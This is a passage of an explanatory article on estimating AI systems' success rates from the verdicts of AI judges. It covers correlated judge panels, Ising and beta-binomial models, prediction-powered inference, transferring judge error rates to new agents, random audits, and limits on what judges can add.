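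Li and colleagues also measured the panel without assuming that each item has one correct label. They compared the share of models that chose each label with the share of people who did. The panel matched the full set of human labels as well as 2.3 randomly chosen people would for MNLI, 3.8 for SNLI and 3.4 for AlphaNLI. Doubling the panel to 64 models would raise these numbers by at most about 0.1 if the new models resembled the existing ones.

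Another measure counts the different ways in which the models' answers depart from the human ones, and gives 4.2, 6.5 and 6.5. The models are therefore more varied than the figure of two votes suggests, but variety alone does not make a panel accurate, because models can differ from one another when some are further from the human answers.

Choosing judges carefully may help more than adding judges. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and allowed up to two replacements. In every case, the best choice of replacements made the majority vote more accurate, by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points. The largest gain came on SNLI, where the majority vote of the top seven models was 85.9% accurate. Replacing the fourth- and sixth-best models with the eleventh- and twenty-ninth-best raised this to 88.6%, higher than the full panel or any single model. The strong models made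 the same mistakes as one another, so weaker models that made different mistakes were more useful.

These gains are probably overstated, because Li and colleagues used the same 1,000 items to choose each panel from thousands of candidates and to measure its accuracy. The selection also required the human labels. A simpler rule, taking at most one model from each company, barely increased the variety of nine-judge panels.

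### Asking one model several times

A developer can also collect many votes from a single model, because a language model's output is partly random and its answer to the same question may vary. Majority voting over these samples removes the random error but not a stable mistake, because the model's usual answer acts like the rumour in the earlier example. If that answer is right on 85% of claims and the model gives it 90% of the time, a single sample is right on 78% of claims. A majority of eleven samples is right on almost exactly 85%, and further samples add almost nothing.

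Zhang and Martinez measured how stable such tendencies are. Seven models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters judged whether answers to reasoning questions were correct. Each model judged 250 answers ten times under each of three prompts, for 52,500 judgments in total. On the 150 answers from the easier set, about half of which were correct, the correlation between repeated judgments, given whether the answer was correct, was between 0.50 and 0.93. Ten samples were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, and even unlimited samples would have been equivalent to no more than two.

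In a simulation of how this affects accuracy, 30% of the answers were correct, and the judge accepted 15% of the wrong answers and rejected 10% of the correct ones.

| Correlation between samples | One sample right | Majority of ten right | Beta-binomial model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.3% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.25 | 86.5% | 92.7% | 93.8% |
| 0.50 | 86.4% | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| 0.75 | 86.2% | 86.7% | 86.8% |
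| 0.90 | 86.5% | 86.5% | 86.3% |

At the correlations found in real models, a majority of ten gains about two points at best in this simulation, and often nothing.

The last column uses a model that Zhang and Martinez designed for correlated samples. Each case has its own probability of receiving a yes, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. The distribution's mean is the judge's sensitivity if the state is yes and 1 minus its specificity if the state is no. Given the case's probability, the samples are independent. A single number ρ, the correlation between two samples from the same case given its state, measures how widely the probabilities are spread.

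The model's four unknowns are the prevalence, the sensitivity, the specificity and ρ. Four samples per case provide four equations, but for some values these have two valid solutions. Five samples are enough for almost all values, provided that the balanced accuracy is above 0.5, which excludes the label-swapped solution. If ρ is 1, every sample for a case repeats the first, so more samples add no information.

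Even below that limit, the estimate of how often stable mistakes occur depends on assuming that the probabilities follow a beta distribution. If the judge always accepts a wrong answer, its ten yeses look the same as ten yeses for a correct answer. The statistical model estimates how common such cases are from the cases with mixed judgments, and this estimate can be wrong if the true probabilities follow a different distribution.

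Zhang and Martinez compared the beta-binomial model with one that treats samples as independent, using the real judgments from 42 combinations of judge, prompt and question set. The independent model underestimated the sum of the two error rates in all 42, typically by 31 percentage points, and its 95% intervals for the rate of false acceptances never contained the value calculated from human labels. The beta-binomial intervals contained it in 90% of combinations on the easier questions, but they were about 53 percentage points wide on average. In the simulation, where the two error rates added up to 25%, the beta-binomial model underestimated this sum by 10 percentage points when ρ was 0.75 and by 19 when ρ was 0.9. The model is therefore more useful for showing how uncertain the error rates are than for correcting a judge's stable mistakes.

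### Using the pattern of agreement

With several different judges, an observer can also model how their votes depend on one another. Balasubramanian and colleagues use *Ising models*, which physicists developed to describe magnets. In each state, the probability of a pattern of votes is proportional to

exp(sum of hⱼ over judges who say yes + sum of Wⱼₖ over pairs who both say yes)

Here hⱼ describes judge j's own tendency to say yes, and Wⱼₖ describes how strongly judges j and k tend to say yes together. If W is the same in both states, it cancels when the observer compares the two probabilities. The best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights and a threshold that allow for the dependence between judges. If W differs between the states, the best rule also depends on which pairs of judges agree.

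This can matter even when every judge is better than chance in both states. Suppose that about 30% of a very large panel says yes to any false claim. About 90% says yes to 80% of true claims, but the other 20% of true claims mislead most judges, and only 10% of the panel says yes to them. Each judge then has a sensitivity of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.7. A rule that assumes independence rejects the misleading true claims, so it gets 20% of true claims wrong however many judges there are. An observer who knows how the votes arise can correctly accept a claim when only 10% of judges say yes, because false claims receive 30%. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that Ising models can produce this kind of gap in accuracy, which remains however large the panel becomes.

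But the votes alone don't show that claims with 10% yes votes belong in the same group as claims with 90%. The votes would look the same if the claims with 10% were false and few judges found them convincing. Which of these possibilities an Ising model favors depends on its assumptions about how votes interact, which could be wrong.

In tests with six judges, Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted the models to unlabelled votes and then measured their accuracy against known labels.

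| Task | Simple majority | Weighted majority | Ising, same W in both states | Ising, different W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a passage answers a question | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Whether a comment is toxic | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Whether a summary is correct | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

These gains are much larger than those Kohli found from weighting, but the results are not directly comparable because the tasks and judges were different. The summaries are a fairly objective test because the incorrect ones contain factual errors that the dataset's creators inserted.

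The more flexible Ising model needs a larger panel and more data. With K judges it has K(K + 1) + 1 unknowns, including the prevalence, and the votes give 2ᴷ − 1 equations. Four judges give 21 unknowns and only 15 equations, while six give 43 unknowns and 63 equations. As Goodman's example showed, enough equations do not guarantee a unique solution. The proofs of better performance also assume that the observer knows the true model, and Balasubramanian and colleagues leave open whether their approximate fitting procedure reliably finds it.

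### Separating quality from shared bias

Another approach is to estimate the shared influences themselves. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that judges' scores depend on the quality of an answer and on a few *confounders*, such as the answer's length or style, which affect several judges. It also assumes that some pairs of judges may be directly connected, but that most are not.

For numerical scores, the method starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix. If the scores and the hidden factors are jointly normal, the entry for two judges is zero when they have no direct connection and no hidden factor in common. Direct connections add a few isolated nonzero entries, while a factor that affects many judges adds a broad, regular pattern. Zhao and colleagues separate the two and use the eigenvectors of the broad pattern to estimate how each factor affects each judge.

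The proof of identifiability assumes that the factors are independent, differ in strength and affect the judges in *orthogonal* ways, which means that multiplying two factors' effects on each judge and summing the products gives zero. Orthogonality fails if, for example, every judge gives higher scores both to better answers and to longer ones, because all the products are then positive. The estimates remain close to the truth if the violation is small, but it may not be small when all the judges share a bias.

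For yes-or-no votes, the method divides the judges into three groups that must be independent once quality and the confounder are known. It then recovers how the judges vote on each of four hidden classes of answers, such as good long answers and bad long answers, much as the three-source method does for two states. Zhao and colleagues report that their approach reduced errors by up to 26.8% across 12 public benchmarks.

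Neither version can identify which factor is quality from the scores alone. By default, Zhao and colleagues assume quality is the strongest influence the judges share. If length affected the scores more than quality did, the method would treat length as quality and reward long answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of answers rated by people when this assumption is in doubt.

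## Correcting AI judges with a small set of verified answers

An AI judge can grade thousands of answers from another AI system, but people can check only a few because checking is slow and expensive. Developers therefore often let the judge grade every answer and use a small random sample of verified answers to correct the judge's estimate of the overall pass rate.

Suppose source A from the running example is the judge. People verify 200 answers and find that 120 are correct. The judge passes 108 of the correct answers and 16 of the 80 incorrect ones, so its measured sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity 0.8. It also passes 63% of 10,000 unverified answers.

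With these error rates, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a success rate of (0.63 − 0.2)/0.7 = 61.4%. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the judge's average error instead:

estimate = pass rate on unverified answers + average of (truth − verdict) on verified answers

The judge passes 62% of the verified answers and 60% are correct, so the estimate is 63% − 2% = 61%.

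If the error rates come from the same random sample, both methods are versions of one formula:

estimate = share of verified answers that are correct + λ × (pass rate on unverified answers − pass rate on verified answers)

Setting λ to 1 gives prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 1/(sensitivity + specificity − 1) gives the error-rate correction. PPI++, a later version of prediction-powered inference, sets λ to the value that makes the estimate most precise.

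| Method | λ | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified answers alone | 0 | 60.0% | 3.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | 61.0% | 2.7 points |
| Error-rate correction | 1.43 | 61.4% | 3.5 points |
| PPI++ | 0.70 | 60.7% | 2.5 points |

The judge passes slightly more of the unverified answers than of the verified ones, which suggests that slightly more of them are correct. An answer it passes is correct with probability 0.87, and one it rejects with probability 0.16, so each extra percentage point in the pass rate suggests about 0.7 extra points in the share of correct answers. PPI++ uses this weight. The error-rate correction uses twice as much, which also magnifies chance differences between the two groups, and its estimate here is no more precise than one that ignores the judge.

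*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the error-rate correction for every imperfect judge that is better than chance. For yes-or-no verdicts, no method is more precise than PPI++ under the same assumptions.

The error-rate correction can use verified answers from a collection with a different success rate from the answers being evaluated, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. But the judge's average error changes with the success rate. Judge A overstates success by 2 points when 60% of answers are correct, and understates it by 7 points when 90% are. Prediction-powered inference corrects for the average error, so it needs a random sample of the answers being evaluated. However, it makes no assumption about how the judge errs.

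The paper also tested these methods on people's choices between answers from Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. It treated 10% of the 414 to 494 choices for each pair of models as verified. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points in width for PPI++, 35 to 44 for prediction-powered inference and 76 to 96 for the error-rate correction. By the standard formula, the verified choices alone would have given intervals no wider than about 26 points, so these weak judges seem to have added no precision.

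A better judge can help even if it is badly biased. In *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the judge's pass rate on a benchmark called R-Judge was off by about 13 percentage points. Three methods of this kind corrected the bias and gave intervals 16% to 20% narrower than those from verified answers alone. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 1.4 to 1.6 times as many verified answers.

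### Carrying error rates over to a new system

Verifying a new sample for every system is expensive, so developers may want to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them. Suppose the judge measured at 0.9 and 0.8 grades a new system whose mistakes are more convincing, so that its specificity falls to 0.6. The new system succeeds on 60% of tasks. The judge passes

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70%

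and the correction turns this into (0.7 − 0.2)/0.7 = 71%, which is further from the truth than the raw figure. Verifying more of the old system's answers wouldn't help. The error can also reverse a ranking. If a rival system succeeds on 65% of tasks and the judge grades it with the original error rates, its corrected score is 65%, so it ranks below the worse system.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the error for the general case. With unlimited data, the corrected figure is too high by

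(success rate × change in sensitivity − failure rate × change in specificity) / (old sensitivity + old specificity − 1)

In the example this is 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.7, or 11.4 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* found a larger failure with real models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, could hardly tell Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones, with a sensitivity and specificity that added up to only 1.09, compared with 1.38 for Qwen. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with the same error rates for both models widened the gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also gave the wrong order, with a corrected gap of 21.8 points.

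Measuring Mistral Large's error rates separately for each model it judged removed the false confidence, but the interval for the gap then ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap.

The paper recommends comparing the judge's error rates on each system before sharing them. This requires verified answers from every system, which removes much of the benefit of sharing, and the comparison can still miss a problem. On mathematics questions, the two models differed by 0.3 points and the judge's measured quality did not differ significantly between them, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that excluded zero.

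### When error rates carry over, and when only a range is possible

Ameur and colleagues study *agents*, AI systems that complete a task through a series of actions. The judge reads a record of these actions, called a trajectory. Ameur and colleagues assume that the judge's error rates depend only on observable features of the trajectory, such as its length, and not on which agent produced it. The judge's error rates on one agent's trajectories then apply to other agents' trajectories of the same kind, but its average error rates can differ between agents that produce different kinds of trajectories.

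This could explain the specificity of 0.6 in the example. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 for all trajectories, but its specificity is 0.8 for short ones and 0.4 for long ones. The original sample contained only short trajectories. Half of the new agent's trajectories are long, and it succeeds on 60% of each kind. The judge passes 62% of the short trajectories and 78% of the long ones. If people had also measured its error rates on long trajectories, the developer could correct each kind separately:

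- short trajectories: (0.62 − 0.2)/0.7 = 60%
- long trajectories: (0.78 − 0.6)/0.3 = 60%

The correction works if the verified sample includes both successes and failures for every kind of trajectory the new agent produces, and the judge is informative about each kind.

If nobody has verified any long trajectories, the judge is the only source on them and its reliability is unknown, so its verdicts are consistent with any success rate. Half of the trajectories are short and 60% of those succeed, which contributes 30 percentage points to the overall rate. The long ones could contribute anywhere from 0 to 50, so the developer can report only that the agent succeeds on between 30% and 80% of tasks.

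Covering every kind of trajectory can take many verified answers. In one simulation, Ameur and colleagues divided trajectories into 48 kinds by length, type of task and number of tool calls, and required at least five verified successes and five verified failures for each kind. The kinds that met this minimum made up 21% of the new agent's work in a sample of 600 verified trajectories, and 80% in a sample of 4,800. Correcting each kind separately, using average rates where data were missing, gave a mean error of 18.8 points with the smaller sample and 7.7 with the larger.

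### Random audits

A random audit of the new agent's own trajectories avoids the need to carry anything over. Ameur and colleagues use a method called augmented inverse-probability weighting, which extends prediction-powered inference to audits that check some trajectories more often than others. The developer first predicts each trajectory's probability of success from the judge's verdict and the trajectory's features. People then check each trajectory with a known probability, and its contribution to the average is

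- prediction, if nobody checks it
- prediction + (truth − prediction) / probability of a check, if somebody does

Suppose the prediction for a failed task is 0.7 and the probability of a check is 0.1. The task contributes 0.7 if nobody checks it and 0.7 − 7 = −6.3 if somebody does. Its expected contribution is 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 6.3 = 0, the correct value for a failed task. The expected contribution is correct for any prediction, as long as the prediction doesn't use the result of that task's own check, so bad predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

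In the simulation with 48 kinds of trajectory, auditing a random 12% of the new agent's work reduced the mean error to about 2 points. In another simulation, with four agents, carrying over average error rates produced errors of up to 24.5 points and never gave the correct ranking in 250 runs. Audits kept the average error for every agent below 0.3 points.

Developers may also be tempted to stop an audit as soon as the result looks clear. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated ordinary 95% intervals after every task, all the intervals in an audit contained the true rate in only 53.5% of simulated audits. With wider intervals designed for repeated checking, this rose to 99.5%.

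All of these tests used simulated or partly simulated data, and nobody has yet tested the full procedure on real agents with live judges. The only results from real agents are figures that Ameur and colleagues quote from an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of web agents' trajectories with expert labels. Three judges had sensitivities of 0.84 to 0.88 on the shortest third of trajectories, but 0.18 to 0.48 on the longest third. This suggests that the problem is real, although length may not be its cause.

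### Limiting how bad the judge can be

With few verified answers, a judge's measured error rates can be far from the true ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts each error rate to an interval and finds the most probable success rate within those limits.

In the example with 200 verified answers, knowing the error rates exactly would reduce the standard error from 2.5 points to 0.7. But a wrong value would cause a bias that collecting more data would not remove. If the developer set the specificity 5 points away from its true value, the estimate would be off by about 2.7 points, which would cancel the gain. Shen and colleagues show that using slightly wrong values can still help when data are scarce, because the reduction in random error is then larger than the bias.

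The method can use limits from outside knowledge, but in their experiments Shen and colleagues calculate the limits from the verified answers. They use 75% credible intervals, which in the example would allow a sensitivity of about 0.86 to 0.92 and a specificity of about 0.74 to 0.84. These limits add no new information about the judge, but they make the estimate steadier by excluding less plausible error rates. They also introduce some bias. The proofs cover only fixed values, so they don't apply to these limits.

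The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, on a set of toxic comments and a set of possibly unsafe AI answers. Having about 10% more verified answers would give a similar improvement. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and setting separate limits for each group increased the reduction to about 23% on the comments and just over 30% on the AI answers. The gains were largest when verified answers were scarce.

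### A judge no better than the system it grades

New systems are often more capable than the models available to judge them. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that using such a judge can at best halve the number of verified answers needed. The result covers every unbiased method that verifies a uniform random sample and assumes nothing further about how the judge errs.

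The value of a judge depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. Even with unlimited verdicts, the verified answers are worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their actual number. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed 1/2 if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the system's answers, but at least half the time.

Suppose a system answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. The most useful judge with that many mistakes rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones. The 800 answers it passes are all correct, but only verification can separate the right answers from the wrong ones among the 200 it rejects. The variance of a yes-or-no fact is p(1−p), which is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for an answer before the judge's verdict. After the verdict, it is zero for the 800 passed answers and 0.25 for the 200 rejected ones, an average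 of 0.05. The verified answers are therefore as informative as 0.09/0.05 = 1.8 times as many would be without the judge. As the system and the judge both improve, this factor approaches 2 but never reaches it.

When the correlation is this low (ρ² at most 1/2) and the error rates come from the same random sample, the formulas above imply that the error-rate correction is always less precise in large samples than using the verified answers alone.

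A judge that usually agrees with people can still be useless. If a system is right 90% of the time and a judge passes a random 90% of its answers, the judge's verdicts are right 82% of the time and its pass rate equals the system's accuracy. But its verdicts are uncorrelated with whether the answers are correct, so they don't reduce the amount of verification needed. Without correction, a judge that marks other systems by comparing their answers with its own can even reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. If two better systems get all of those right and some of the rest, for totals of 90% and 95%, the judge scores them at 90% and 85% respectively.

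In Dorner and colleagues' tests on exam questions and chatbot answers, the best possible factor was usually below 2 and often far below it. With yes-or-no verdicts, it exceeded 2 only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Replacing the verdicts with the judge's probabilities raised the factor slightly, but it stayed below 2 for systems about as capable as the judge.

The limit is higher when checking an answer is easier than producing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises to a factor of 4, and if it makes a tenth as many, to 20. The theorem also doesn't cover biased methods, such as that of Shen and colleagues. Choosing which answers to verify might also help, although Dorner and colleagues found that sampling separately from different groups of answers rarely raised the factor above 2 for leading models.

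### Calibrating a panel of judges

Verified answers can also show how much to trust a panel's verdict on a single case. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) compares two ways of using them. One keeps only the judges that were most accurate on the verified cases, and the other keeps every judge and learns a weight for each. Both then *calibrate* the result, adjusting the panel's probabilities so that answers given an 80% probability are correct about 80% of the time.

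Li tested panels of 38 to 174 judges on four benchmarks in which each case is a choice between two answers. Half of the cases supplied the verified answers, and the other half formed the test. The measure was log-loss, which penalises a panel for giving the correct answer a low probability.

| Benchmark | Judges | Log-loss, all judges | Log-loss, best five | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 38 | 0.016 | 0.019 | 19% |
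| RewardBench | 104 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 31% |
| RewardBench 2 | 174 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 123% |
| LLMBar | 53 | 0.012 | 0.014 | 22% |

Weak judges can help because verified answers show which judges' verdicts to discount or reverse. Disagreement from weak judges can also show that a case is uncertain. If every judge's reliability is known exactly, adding judges can never worsen the best probabilities one can estimate from their verdicts.

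Without calibration, dropping weak judges sometimes improved accuracy, so the advice applies to estimating probabilities rather than just picking a winner. The differences are also small in absolute terms, since even a log-loss of 0.019 corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 98%. This design also needs about 1,500 verified cases for RewardBench, far more than a small audit.

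### When the verification is unreliable

All of these corrections treat the human check as the truth. Suppose 60% of answers are correct, but human checkers accept 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the incorrect ones. They accept 58% of all answers, and with enough data, PPI++ and the error-rate correction both converge on 58%. If the checkers' mistakes are independent of the judge's, the judge will look worse than it is, with a measured sensitivity of 0.85 instead of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.70 instead of 0.8. If the checkers and the judge both accept the same persuasive wrong answers, the judge can look better than it is.

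Verified answers can depend heavily on who supplied them. *EuroExec* (2026), in which experts evaluated language models on executive decisions, acknowledges that another group of experts would have produced different numbers. In one test in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored only 15 of the 54 code directories, and a model calibrated against those scores labelled the other 39. The judge's reported agreement with the "truth" is therefore mostly agreement with another model.

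When experts disagree, the developer must first decide which state to estimate. If success means the approval of a typical expert, one randomly chosen expert per answer is enough for a valid estimate, assuming these experts represent the people whose approval matters. If correctness doesn't depend on the experts' opinions, the experts are themselves unreliable sources. If their error rates are known, the developer can correct their verdicts too, and in the example (0.58 − 0.1)/0.8 gives 60%. If the error rates are unknown, the three-source method needs at least three experts who err independently.

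Some answers are too difficult for anyone to check. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) proposes a way to score the risk that a panel's verdict is wrong without using verified answers. The score rises when the judges are divided, when a judge's confidence doesn't fit the other judges' verdicts, or when verdicts change with the order of the answers or the wording of the instructions. On a set of exam questions, the majority was wrong in 23% of all cases, but in only 6% of the half with the lowest risk scores. On people's preferences between chatbot answers, the figures were 34% and 20%. But because the score measures how firm the panel's consensus is, it would be low if every judge confidently made the same mistake regardless of order or wording.

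To estimate a success rate for answers that nobody can check, the developer must assume something about the judges' errors. One option is to assume that a judge errs as often on these answers as on similar ones that people could verify. Ameur and colleagues' results show how wrong this can be if the harder answers are of a different kind. Another option is to assume that three or more judges err independently, but panels of language models usually don't.

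Assuming only that the dependence between judges stays below some limit is weaker, and gives a range for the success rate instead of a single figure. In one of Ameur and colleagues' simulations, three judges shared an influence and the true success rate was 52.5%. Assuming independence gave 50.2%, while allowing for the actual amount of dependence gave a range from 41.3% to 59.7%. The limit can't be estimated from the judges' verdicts, so it has to come from outside evidence, such as verified answers to easier questions. Using those answers assumes that the judges' errors are no more strongly related on the questions nobody can check than on the easier ones.
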